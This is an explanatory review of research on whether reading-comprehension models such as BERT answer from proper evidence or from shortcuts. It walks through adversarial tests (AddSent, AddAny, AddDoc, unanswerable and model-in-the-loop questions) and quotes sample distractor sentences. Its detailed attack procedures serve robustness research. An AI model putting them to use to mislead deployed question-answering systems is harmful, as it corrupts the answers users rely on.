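# Do reading-comprehension models such as BERT use the right evidence or shortcuts?

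## How a reading-comprehension model picks an answer, and what counts as the right evidence

Reading comprehension means answering a question from a passage that comes with it. In its most studied form, span extraction, the answer is always a stretch of words in the passage, and a model answers by choosing where that stretch starts and ends. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, outscored people on the standard test of this task. But a model gets the same score whether it chose the right words because the passage justifies them or because some cue happens to coincide with them. Researchers were already studying which of these reading-comprehension models do, and how to tell, in 2017, before BERT existed, and they have since studied the same question in BERT and related models.

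### The task and its main dataset

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a paragraph on meteorology, which describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A person finds the sentence about precipitation falling and works out that "under" here introduces a cause, not a place. But a much cruder rule, finding "falls" and taking the next noun, gives the same answer.

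The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains 107,785 question-answer pairs of this sort on 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar and colleagues split the articles into paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers in the text. They told workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph, which was sensible because a question that repeats its answer sentence tests very little.

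When the SQuAD team labelled 192 questions by hand, every one differed from its answer sentence in vocabulary or syntax, but only 13.6% required combining several sentences. For most SQuAD questions, then, the justification is in a single sentence, and finding that sentence is a large part of the task. The team's model, a logistic regression with hand-built features such as counts of matching words, picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time but got the exact answer for only about 40% of questions.

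### How BERT scores a span

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) train their model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia and no questions. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. It also gives the model pairs of passages, half consecutive and half randomly matched, and has it classify each pair as one or the other. The resulting network turns each word in a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on all the words around it.

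The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on SQuAD. The question and the passage enter the network as one sequence, with a marker between them and a tag on each word to tell question from passage. For each word *i* the last layer yields a vector Tᵢ. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, S for "start" and E for "end", and adjusts them together with everything else in the network. The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

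Pᵢ = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where S·Tᵢ is the dot product of the two vectors, a single number that is large when they point the same way, and the sum runs over all the words in the paragraph. The end has the same formula with E in place of S. A span from word *i* to word *j* then gets the score

score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

and the model returns the span with the highest score among those in which the end does not come before the start. During training, each example pushes up the log-probability of the correct start and the correct end.

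The training signal consists only of the start and end positions of the answer. The crowdworker who highlighted "gravity" did not record why, so a model that used the word "under" to find the answer gets the same signal as one that picked the noun after "falls".

The formula also makes each word's probability depend on the other words' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three words are candidates for the start of the answer: "gravity" with a score of 4, "drizzle" with 2 and "showers" with 1. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a change elsewhere in the passage raises "drizzle" to 4, the probability of "gravity" drops to 0.49 even though its score is the same. The model can therefore pick an answer using any cue that separates it from the other candidates in the passage, even if the cue is not a reason for the answer, and some passages have very few other candidates.

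### Exact match and F1

Researchers grade the predictions with two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction.

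If the reference answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "Elway", precision is 1 because the one predicted word is in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because the prediction covers one of the two reference words. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, and exact match is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the grader keeps the highest F1. The final score is the average over all questions.

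The human scores come from the same procedure. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question and graded the second against the others as if it were a prediction. On the first version of the dataset, this gave 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, as Devlin and colleagues report it, humans scored 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1, while the best BERT system, an ensemble of seven models, scored 87.4 and 93.2.

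Most of the human shortfall comes from disagreement over how many words to include in the answer, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and hardly any comes from misreading. BERT's margin over people therefore means that it was better at predicting which words a crowdworker would highlight. That is a real achievement, but both metrics only compare strings of words and don't measure how the answer was found.

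### Shortcuts

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually clear example of a question that a model can answer with a shortcut. In the example passage, the Scholastic magazine began as a one-page journal in September 1876. The question is when the Scholastic journal came out. To answer as intended, a model must recognise that the journal in the question, the magazine and the "one-page journal" are the same thing, and that "came out" here means "began". But the question starts with "when" and the passage contains only one date, so a model can answer correctly by picking the date, without taking either step. The same rule would wrongly give September 1876 if the question were when the magazine closed.

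A shortcut is a cue that often coincides with the correct answer in a dataset but does not justify it. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) count a feature as spurious if even one valid example of the task contradicts it. The rule about dates is spurious by this test, because a passage with two dates contradicts it.

A "when" question asks for a time, so a careful reader also looks for a date. The mistake is to rely on the date alone, and Lai and colleagues describe shortcuts as tricks that use partial evidence. Shortcuts are hard to catch partly because the cue is often part of the proper justification.

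Answer type, the cue in the Scholastic case, is one of several that recur in this literature. To study it, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, used a fixed rule. An item is a shortcut example if the passage contains only one named entity of the answer's type. If the passage contains two or more, the item is an anti-shortcut example, and relying on answer type will tend to produce a wrong answer. The rule covers only answers that are named entities, so it excludes plain noun phrases such as "property damage", which make up 31.8% of the answers in SQuAD's development set. An earlier paper, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), used a similar heuristic to look for questions whose opening words, such as "who" or "how many", leave only one candidate answer.

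The answer tends to lie in the sentence that most resembles the question, so a model can find it by word overlap and ignore what the sentence asserts. Shinoda and colleagues define the most similar sentence as the one that shares the longest unbroken run of words with the question, while Mikula and colleagues count the words that the question and the passage have in common. The cue fails when a passage also contains a sentence that resembles the question without answering it. Researchers call this a distractor sentence and have used such sentences as a separate test.

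The answer's position in the passage is an even cruder cue. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers, nearly a third, are in the first sentence of the passage. *Look to the Right* (2022) separately examines relative position, meaning whether the answer comes before or after the words that the passage shares with the question.

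Another cue is closeness to question words, often combined with answer type. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, quote a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists three buildings, each with its years in brackets. The word "when" narrows the answer to three candidates, and choosing the one next to "St. Kazimierz Church" gives the correct answer, 1688–1692. Weissenborn and colleagues designed a small network, FastQA, around these two cues and found that it performed nearly as well as far more elaborate systems. FastQA could learn more than the two cues, but their analysis of its answers indicated that it mostly followed them.

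I doubt that anyone would call the St. Kazimierz rule a plain mistake, and the example shows how blurred the line can be.

By convention, years in brackets after a building's name refer to that building, so their closeness to the name is very nearly the right reason for choosing them. But a rule based on closeness doesn't check whether they are the years of construction.

Mikula and colleagues add answer length to the list of cues, because models trained on SQuAD make more errors when the correct answer is long. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) sorts the known shortcuts into entity type, text overlap, position and statistical bias, and warns that researchers may have missed many others. Shinoda and colleagues found signs that models use a mixture of cues.

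### What would count as the right evidence

Calling something a shortcut presupposes a view of the proper route. The right evidence for an answer is the set of words in the question and passage that a competent reader would accept as justifying it. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, build this idea into a definition of human-level competence at a task, with three conditions:

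- the system performs the task correctly;
- in doing so it draws predominantly on information whose relevance a competent speaker would recognise too;
- it does so consistently when the data shift in ways that pose no challenge to such a speaker.

They argue that all three conditions are necessary. Correct answers are not enough, because a model can extract the right information through a wrong process. Requiring the right process as well is still not enough, because a model could have memorised both the answers and the way to reach them for a limited set of examples. They therefore also require that the strategy carry over to new cases.

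One of their examples asks for the birthplace of the author of a book on Machiavelli. The passage mentions two places, Germany and the United States. A careful reader works out that the "he" who was born in Germany is Leo Strauss, the author. A heuristic of choosing the location closer to the word "born" also gives Germany. Under the definition, the link from "he" to Strauss is part of the evidence, so a model that does not use it fails the condition on information even though its answer is correct.

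The definition requires only that a competent person would find the information relevant once it was pointed out, not that the person would have used it. It tolerates errors, since people make them too, and it allows for valid patterns that people had not noticed. If a system predicted patients' outcomes from a drug interaction unknown to medicine, experts could examine the pattern and come to accept it, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues would count that as a discovery. They would not accept predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films, which have no relevance to patients' outcomes.

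People skim too, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out, and superficial cues mislead even capable students. Someone in a hurry who scans the Scholastic passage for a date is taking the shortcut that Lai and colleagues describe, so it would be odd to expect models to be more thorough than human readers. But if a passage contains three dates, the same person will normally go back and read it. The condition on shifts captures this difference, because a competent reader has another method to use when the quick one fails.

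The condition on information is the hardest to apply, because "predominantly" is a matter of degree and researchers have to infer what a network relied on. They can do this, for example, through attribution, which scores each input word by its contribution to the prediction, or by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Available, used, or indispensable

Three questions need separate evidence: whether a dataset can be solved by a shortcut, whether a model uses that shortcut, and whether the model can manage without it. Ko and colleagues' experiments on answer position provide some evidence on each.

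Nearly a third of the training answers in SQuAD lie in the first sentence of the passage, so always looking there would often find the right sentence. This statistic describes the dataset and doesn't show whether a trained model follows that rule.

BERT trained on all of SQuAD shows no sign of relying on the answer's position. It scored 88.68 F1 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest. Ko and colleagues then trained BERT only on the 28,263 examples with first-sentence answers, and it scored 85.81 on first-sentence questions but 12.12 on the others. The smaller training set does not explain the drop. Over the whole development set, this model scored 37.48, while BERT trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 85.06. Reliance on a shortcut is thus a property of a particular trained model, not of BERT in general.

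A model trained on the skewed examples could have done much better. Ko and colleagues used the same examples but added debiasing, which means training a model to rely less on a known shortcut, and the score on later-sentence questions rose from 12.12 to 79.79. The examples therefore contained enough information to learn a better strategy, but ordinary training did not use it.

If a model shows no gap, it probably isn't relying on the cue being tested, but it may be relying on others. BERT scores evenly across positions, for example, but could still depend heavily on word overlap. A gap can also mislead, because anti-shortcut examples may be harder for everyone. Mikula and colleagues therefore measure the same gap for human annotators and treat that much of it as natural difficulty.

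When a shortcut gives the right answer, a correct response doesn't show whether the model used it. A model that connects "begun" with "come out" and a model that looks for a date both return September 1876. To tell them apart, researchers have to add a second date to the passage, remove the words that only the first model needs, or find a way to trace the prediction back through the network.

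## Adding a misleading sentence to the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built an automatic test for SQuAD that adds a rival answer to the passage. One passage describes Peyton Manning as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, at 39, and names John Elway as the previous record holder, who led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, a reading-comprehension design from 2016, correctly answers "John Elway".

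Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model's answer changed to "Jeff Dean". The new sentence looks a lot like the question because it has a quarterback, a person's name, a number close to 38 and a bowl with a Roman numeral. But it gives nobody's age, and the game in it does not exist.

### How AddSent writes the sentence

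Jia and Liang's procedure, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Their example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a space of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
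2. The program invents an answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. People's names get "Jeff Dean", and the answer in this example gets "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

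The added sentence does not change the correct answer, mainly because of the first step. A statement about NBC's foreign distribution cannot answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution.

Up to five versions of the sentence remain after the last step. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If the program finds no word to alter, or the crowdworkers approve no version, the passage stays unchanged. The reported scores therefore include some questions whose passages have no added sentence.

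A variant called AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the model, and every model gets the same sentence.

A third procedure, AddAny, adds ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through them one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that most lowers the expected F1 score, calculated from the model's probabilities. It stops when the model's answer shares no words with the correct one. The resulting string is gibberish and is tailored to one model.

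### Overstability

Computer vision researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier changes its label even though the picture still shows the same thing, so it is oversensitive. Text has no close equivalent of faint noise, because changing even one word can change a sentence's meaning.

Jia and Liang exploit the opposite fault, which they call overstability. An overstable model treats two texts as equivalent even though a change of words has changed the meaning. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence in which Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words, but only the first is about Tesla. An overstable model would accept either as an answer to a question about where Tesla moved.

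The two problems need different repairs, because an oversensitive model has to learn to ignore small changes in its input, while an overstable one has to learn to notice them.

### Results for models and people

Jia and Liang tested their attacks on 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set. They had designed the attacks using four systems, single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of another network, Match-LSTM. They then ran AddSent on these four and on twelve systems they had not used during development. The average F1 of all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A version of Mnemonic Reader did best under AddSent, scoring 46.6, and the SQuAD team's logistic regression fell from 50.4 to 23.2. Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on the first four systems, where it lowered the average F1 to 6.7. A version of AddAny restricted to common words, with none deliberately taken from the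 question, lowered the same four systems' average to 46.1.

These numbers would mean little if the added sentences confused people too, so Jia and Liang showed each question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original passages and 79.5 on AddSent, which looks like a substantial drop.

Most of it probably comes from AddSent keeping the worst of up to five results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of workers answers 97% of questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random. If five groups answer the same unaltered question, all five will be right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Counting the worst result then lowers the score by 11 points, even with no misleading sentence added.

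AddOneSent compares people and models more fairly because it tries only one added sentence per question. People scored 89.2 on it, 3.4 points lower than on the original passages. The sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of about 29 points. When people got an AddSent question wrong after answering the original correctly, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand to see whether any of the added sentences contained a valid answer. They found one such case, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

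### Where the wrong answers came from

On questions that the four main models had answered correctly before the attack, 96.6% of their wrong answers afterward were spans in the added sentence. The models were treating that sentence as the one containing the answer, because wrong answers would have been spread throughout the passage if the extra text had only disturbed the network.

In the 100 failures that Jia and Liang examined, the added sentence had a different name from the question in 75 cases, an antonym of a question word in 33 and a different number or date in 17, with some overlap. A careful reader would use these words to rule the sentence out. In one case, the question was how Kenya curbs corruption, and the model answered "corruption" when the added sentence, written by a crowdworker, was "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

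The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question shared a run of four words with the original passage. This was true of 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang's explanation is that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a short question, that can remove most of the resemblance to the added sentence, while a long question still shares many words with it.

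Both patterns fit a model that compares sentences by how well they match the question. A question that copies a long phrase from the passage makes the true sentence a stronger match, and a short question makes the false one a weaker match. This is a correlation, and questions that copy the passage may be easier for other reasons, but a model that checked names and dates probably wouldn't depend so much on copied wording. Later researchers tried to use attributions to predict which attacks would succeed, which connects this evidence to how individual models work.

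AddSent and AddAny also seem to expose different weaknesses. The AddAny word strings that reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 2.7 F1 left the single Match-LSTM at 48.8, so much of AddAny's effect depends on the model it was fitted to. AddSent sentences transferred between models much better. Those chosen to defeat the single Match-LSTM reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 39.1 F1, below the 46.9 it scored with randomly chosen sentences. AddSent is therefore better evidence than AddAny of a weakness that many models share.

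### Retraining on the attack

The obvious fix is to add misleading sentences to the training data. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole SQuAD training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained a new BiDAF model on the original and altered examples together. It scored 70.4 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for a model trained only on the original examples. On unaltered questions, the new model scored 75.1, slightly below the other model's 75.8.

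Jia and Liang then changed the attack by putting the added sentence at the front of the passage and using different fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of a model trained without added sentences. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed the position and the answers together, the experiment does not show which of the two the model relied on more.

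The training had replaced one shortcut with another. In every altered example, the misleading sentence came last and its fake answer came from a short list, so a model could avoid that sentence without comparing it to the question.

*Power in Numbers* (2024), a one-author study of ELECTRA-small, found the same effect, but stronger. After training with one misleading sentence at the end of each passage, the model scored 84.2 F1 on that attack. It scored below 35 with two or more misleading sentences at the end, and never above 26 with misleading sentences at the front, which was worse than the same model without any such training. After training with four or five misleading sentences at the end, it scored above 75 on all the tests with sentences at the end and above 70 on most of those with sentences at the front, even though the training never placed them there.

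Training on varied misleading sentences seems to help. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) designed AddSentDiverse, which varies the misleading sentences and where they go in the passage. They report a 36.5% increase in F1 across many kinds of attack, with no loss on ordinary SQuAD. But they also gave their model extra information about relations between words, such as antonyms, so the varied sentences cannot account for the whole increase.

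A high score on the attack used for training is therefore weak evidence that a fix has worked. The test has to include kinds of changes that were absent from the training sentences, and even then it covers only the changes its designers thought of. The same problem applies to debiasing methods.

### BERT, RoBERTa and later models

All sixteen models predate BERT, and pre-training could in principle have fixed this weakness in later models. *QAInfomax* (2019) and *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) report scores for the smaller and larger versions of BERT. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) and *InfoBERT* (2020) report scores for RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pre-trained for longer on more text. The table lists each model's F1 after ordinary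 training on SQuAD.

| Who answers | Source | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Jia and Liang | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
| Sixteen early models, average | Jia and Liang | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BERT-base | *QAInfomax* | – | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-large | Yang and colleagues, 2019 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | Yang and colleagues, 2021 | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
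| RoBERTa-large | *InfoBERT* | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |

Pre-training helped a good deal. RoBERTa-large lost 20.6 points on AddSent, about half as many as the early models. But on AddOneSent it still lost 12.9 points and BERT-large lost 20.3, while crowdworkers lost 3.4. On unaltered passages, RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than the crowdworkers, and BERT-large scored within about a point of them.

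The same papers describe attempts to make the models more robust without training them on misleading sentences. In 2019, Yang and colleagues used a method from image classification. During training, they shifted the vectors that represent the words in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained it to answer correctly anyway. BERT-large rose from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent, which they attributed largely to the model's better performance in general. Their 2021 version applies the same shift to every occurrence of a word in the passage and treats words in the question separately. It raised RoBERTa-base from 59.7 to 64.7.

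These gains may be modest because nudging the vectors treats oversensitivity, by training a model to keep its answer when the input barely changes, whereas a distractor sentence exploits overstability. *InfoBERT* instead penalises the network for carrying more information about individual words than the task needs, and reached 78.5 with RoBERTa-large.

A model's average score can also hide how badly it does on the questions where the added sentence matters. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) classifies 728 of the 1,787 items in its copy of AddOneSent as actually distracting. Its baseline model scored 62.7% exact match overall, but 45.3% on the distracting items and 74.7% on the others.

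The newest AddSent scores for an ordinary span-extraction model seem to come from Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, a relative of BERT with 110 million parameters, and its exact match fell from 85.46 on SQuAD to 68.90 on AddSent. One of their breakdowns covers 3,560 items, while Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, so Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh appear to have scored every version of a question separately, which is more lenient than counting only the worst version.

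Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then trained the model on a mixture that included AddSent items, and it scored 89.89, which would nearly close the gap. I put little weight on this result. AddSent has no training set, as *InfoBERT* points out, so the added training items probably came from the evaluation data. The mixture also contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, about as many as in the development set on which they tested the model.

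Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh classify only 20.7% of a smaller ELECTRA model's errors as choosing a distractor, far below Jia and Liang's 96.6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh counted every error, even near misses such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", while Jia and Liang counted only errors on questions the model had answered correctly before the attack.

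Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, ran AddSentDiverse on 9,292 SQuAD questions. BERT fell from 87.09 F1 to 32.47. DeBERTa, a stronger successor, fell from 93.69 to 46.44, and the highest score among the seven fine-tuned models after the change was 57.46. GPT-3.5, a generative model from OpenAI that saw three worked examples in its prompt, fell from 89.64 to 68.04. It started below DeBERTa and finished more than 20 points above it, so a higher score on the original passages did not mean a higher score on the altered ones. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the procedure for adding sentences is different.

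### Distractor documents for questions that need two passages

Some questions require a reader to combine two documents, but a shortcut can let a model answer using only one. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) studied this problem in HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions written to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with those two articles and eight others that a search program selected for their similarity to the question.

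One question asks, in effect, for the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. The first article says that he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the second says that the company is headquartered in Mumbai. But no other article in the set mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for any mention of one, without identifying Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 questions that link two articles in this way and found such a shortcut in 26.

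Their procedure, AddDoc, removes the shortcut by adding a document that names a second headquarters. It copies the article that contains the answer, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi" and replaces the company's name with a title drawn at random from the dataset. The new document describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi. A reader who has found out where Warrier worked can tell that this document is irrelevant.

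Jiang and Bansal also guarded against the problem that had spoiled Jia and Liang's retraining. A title that occurred nowhere else in the set could have let a model spot the fake document, so they also added the genuine article with that title. Each new document replaced an irrelevant one, which kept the total at ten. In a sample of 50 altered questions, they found none in which a fake document contradicted the correct answer.

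The model tested was strong for its time and did not use BERT. When four fake documents were added for each article containing the answer, its exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the failures, its answer included text from an added document. A version of the model that was also trained to mark the sentences containing the evidence scored only slightly higher on the original questions (43.12) but much higher on the altered ones (34.00). The scores on the original questions therefore barely reflected a difference in how the two models found their answers.

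Training on altered examples raised the first model's score to 37.65 and the evidence-marking model's to 44.65. The first model kept its gain when the fake documents were moved to the front (37.72) and fell only to 34.14 when their number doubled. This looks better than Jia and Liang's result, but the same procedure wrote the fake documents for training and testing, so the check is narrower than it may seem. Some questions could not be repaired, such as who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, because one sentence in a single article states both that the film was her first and who produced it.

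*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) extended the idea to generative models by adding plausible but irrelevant paragraphs to multi-hop questions. Every language model tested lost accuracy. GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points with four such paragraphs, even though it had helped write the benchmark.

### Are the added sentences too unnatural to count?

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* classifies AddSent, AddSentDiverse and AddDoc as unnatural. The label seems fair. One AddSent sentence claims that the Alaskan Archipelago consists almost entirely of hamsters, and another gives Jeff Dean's jersey number in a paragraph about Manning and Elway, where no Wikipedia editor would include it. In passages that people write naturally, a model that relies on the sentence most similar to the question will usually be right. On this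 view, the test shows how a model behaves under attack but is weak evidence of how it answers ordinary questions.

The model may give some weight to the game and still answer "Jeff Dean", because the added sentence's resemblance to the question can raise that answer's score more than the wrong game lowers it. A failure shows that the proper evidence did not decide the answer once a strong competitor was present, but it does not show that the model ignored that evidence. The drop from 75.4 to 36.4 is also not an estimate of how many SQuAD questions models answer through shortcuts.

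Chen and colleagues' other tests also give the objection some support, because ordinary variation in wording lowered BERT's score far less than a sentence designed to mislead. BERT lost about 8 points when they paraphrased the questions by translating them into another language and back, compared with about 55 when they added a misleading sentence using AddSentDiverse.

But the objection does not explain why the BiDAF ensemble's chance of keeping its answer depended partly on how closely the question matched the original passage. The attack changed neither the question nor the original text, so the model was probably already using that match. The objection is much stronger against AddAny, whose strings are unlike any normal text and transfer poorly between models.

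The original HotpotQA dataset also contains the shortcut. Jiang and Bansal found their 26 questions among real articles, before they added any fake documents. The fake documents then showed that the model they tested often depended on the absence of competing answers.

Evidence from natural text is more mixed. The survey describes three SQuAD test sets that Miller and colleagues (2020) built to measure how models handle natural changes in the source of the text. Models did worse on two of the three, while people did as well as before. This confirms that the weakness also appears outside artificial attacks, but a new source changes many things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of word overlap. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) reports that training BERT-like models on artificially altered passages also made them better at handling natural alterations. The two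 kinds of change must therefore have something in common, though not necessarily the fault that AddSent exploits. Questions that people write specifically to defeat a model provide another test in more natural language.

How unnatural a distractor is also depends on where the passage comes from. A search engine selects documents because they resemble the query, so it often returns some that look relevant but don't contain the answer. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) simulates this for a generative model by altering one of its search results, so the distractor is still artificial. With an adversarial document, accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 35.09% to 24.56%.

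## Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to build an adversarial dataset is to leave the passage unchanged and have people write new questions about it. The model then reads only genuine article text, which addresses much of the complaint that distractor sentences are unnatural. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) adds questions that the passage does not answer. AdversarialQA (2020) consists of questions that people tested on a particular model as they wrote them and that the model got wrong.

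### Questions without an answer

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model only has to pick the span that looks most closely related to the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) call this guarantee of an answer one root cause of why simple heuristics succeed. They removed it in SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions.

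One of its paragraphs, on endangered species law, mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" in the same sentence as two acts of Congress, from 1929 and 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the name of the 1940 act, as a plausible wrong answer. A model that matches words and answer types will find the right sentence and a name in it, but it will notice that the name is wrong only if it also checks what the name refers to.

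Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for the unanswerable questions, each of which blocks an easy way of spotting them. A question had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a model could detect it from the lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain something of the type the question asked for, because otherwise a model could abstain whenever it found no company or no date. Crowdworkers were shown the existing SQuAD questions for inspiration and wrote up to five unanswerable ones per paragraph. They wrote them without using a model, so the questions target these heuristics in general rather than the errors of one network.

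In a sample of 100 of the new questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym and 9 added or removed a negation. Another 24 asked for information the paragraph does not give. For example, one paragraph reports a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. Seven of the 100 turned out to be answerable.

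To handle unanswerable questions, a model also estimates the probability that there is no answer, and abstains when this exceeds a threshold. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0, a pre-BERT network called DocQA with ELMo word vectors, scored 66.3 F1, while people scored 89.5. Abstaining on every question would have scored 48.9. On the original SQuAD, the same design had scored 85.8 and people 91.2, so the gap grew from 5.4 points to 23.2. The switch to a majority vote for the human score on SQuAD 2.0, which removes individual slips, may explain a little of this increase.

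Questions made unanswerable by a program were much easier than those written by people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues paired questions with the wrong paragraph from the same article, the DocQA model with ELMo scored 83.0 after training. When they changed names and adjectives by rule, much as AddSent does, it scored 89.6. It scored 67.6 on the human-written questions in the development set.

When this model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible answer 54.9% of the time. People who made the same kind of error chose the plausible answer 46.4% of the time. Since the plausible answer also misleads careless human readers, choosing it is weak evidence about how a model works.

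### How models closed the gap

Scores on Stanford's official leaderboard rose quickly. The leading entry in September 2018 had 77.1 F1, and BERT reached 83.1 that November. On 20 March 2019, less than ten months after the first entries, a BERT-based ensemble passed the human score on both metrics, though by only 0.02 points in F1. The highest entry, from June 2021, has 93.2 F1.

These systems had learned to tell the two groups of questions apart. But the training set contains 43,498 unanswerable questions, written by the same process as those in the test set, so a model can also learn how such questions are typically worded. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* describes a 2023 attack by Tran and colleagues that uses negation to make models trained on SQuAD 2.0 classify answerable questions as unanswerable. Those models may have learned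 to treat negation as a sign that a question has no answer.

### Writing questions while a model answers

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) includes a model in the question-writing process. An annotator reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. A model trained on SQuAD immediately answers the same question. If its answer has an F1 overlap of more than 40% with the annotator's, the model wins and the annotator tries again. For example, the model wins if it answers "New York City" when the annotator highlighted "New York". The dataset keeps only the questions on which the model loses.

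Bartolo and colleagues had annotators write questions to defeat BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large separately, and collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions with each model. Researchers usually call the three sets together AdversarialQA. Annotators defeated BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions and BERT with 47.1%. Even RoBERTa, which scored 93.6 F1 on SQuAD's validation questions, failed on 44.0% of the questions written to defeat it.

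A model can also be marked wrong because the question is bad or the annotator's answer is wrong. Bartolo and colleagues therefore gave each validation and test question to three more people and kept it only if at least one gave a matching answer. Between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, with the lowest share in the RoBERTa set. The training questions did not go through this check, so some are probably faulty.

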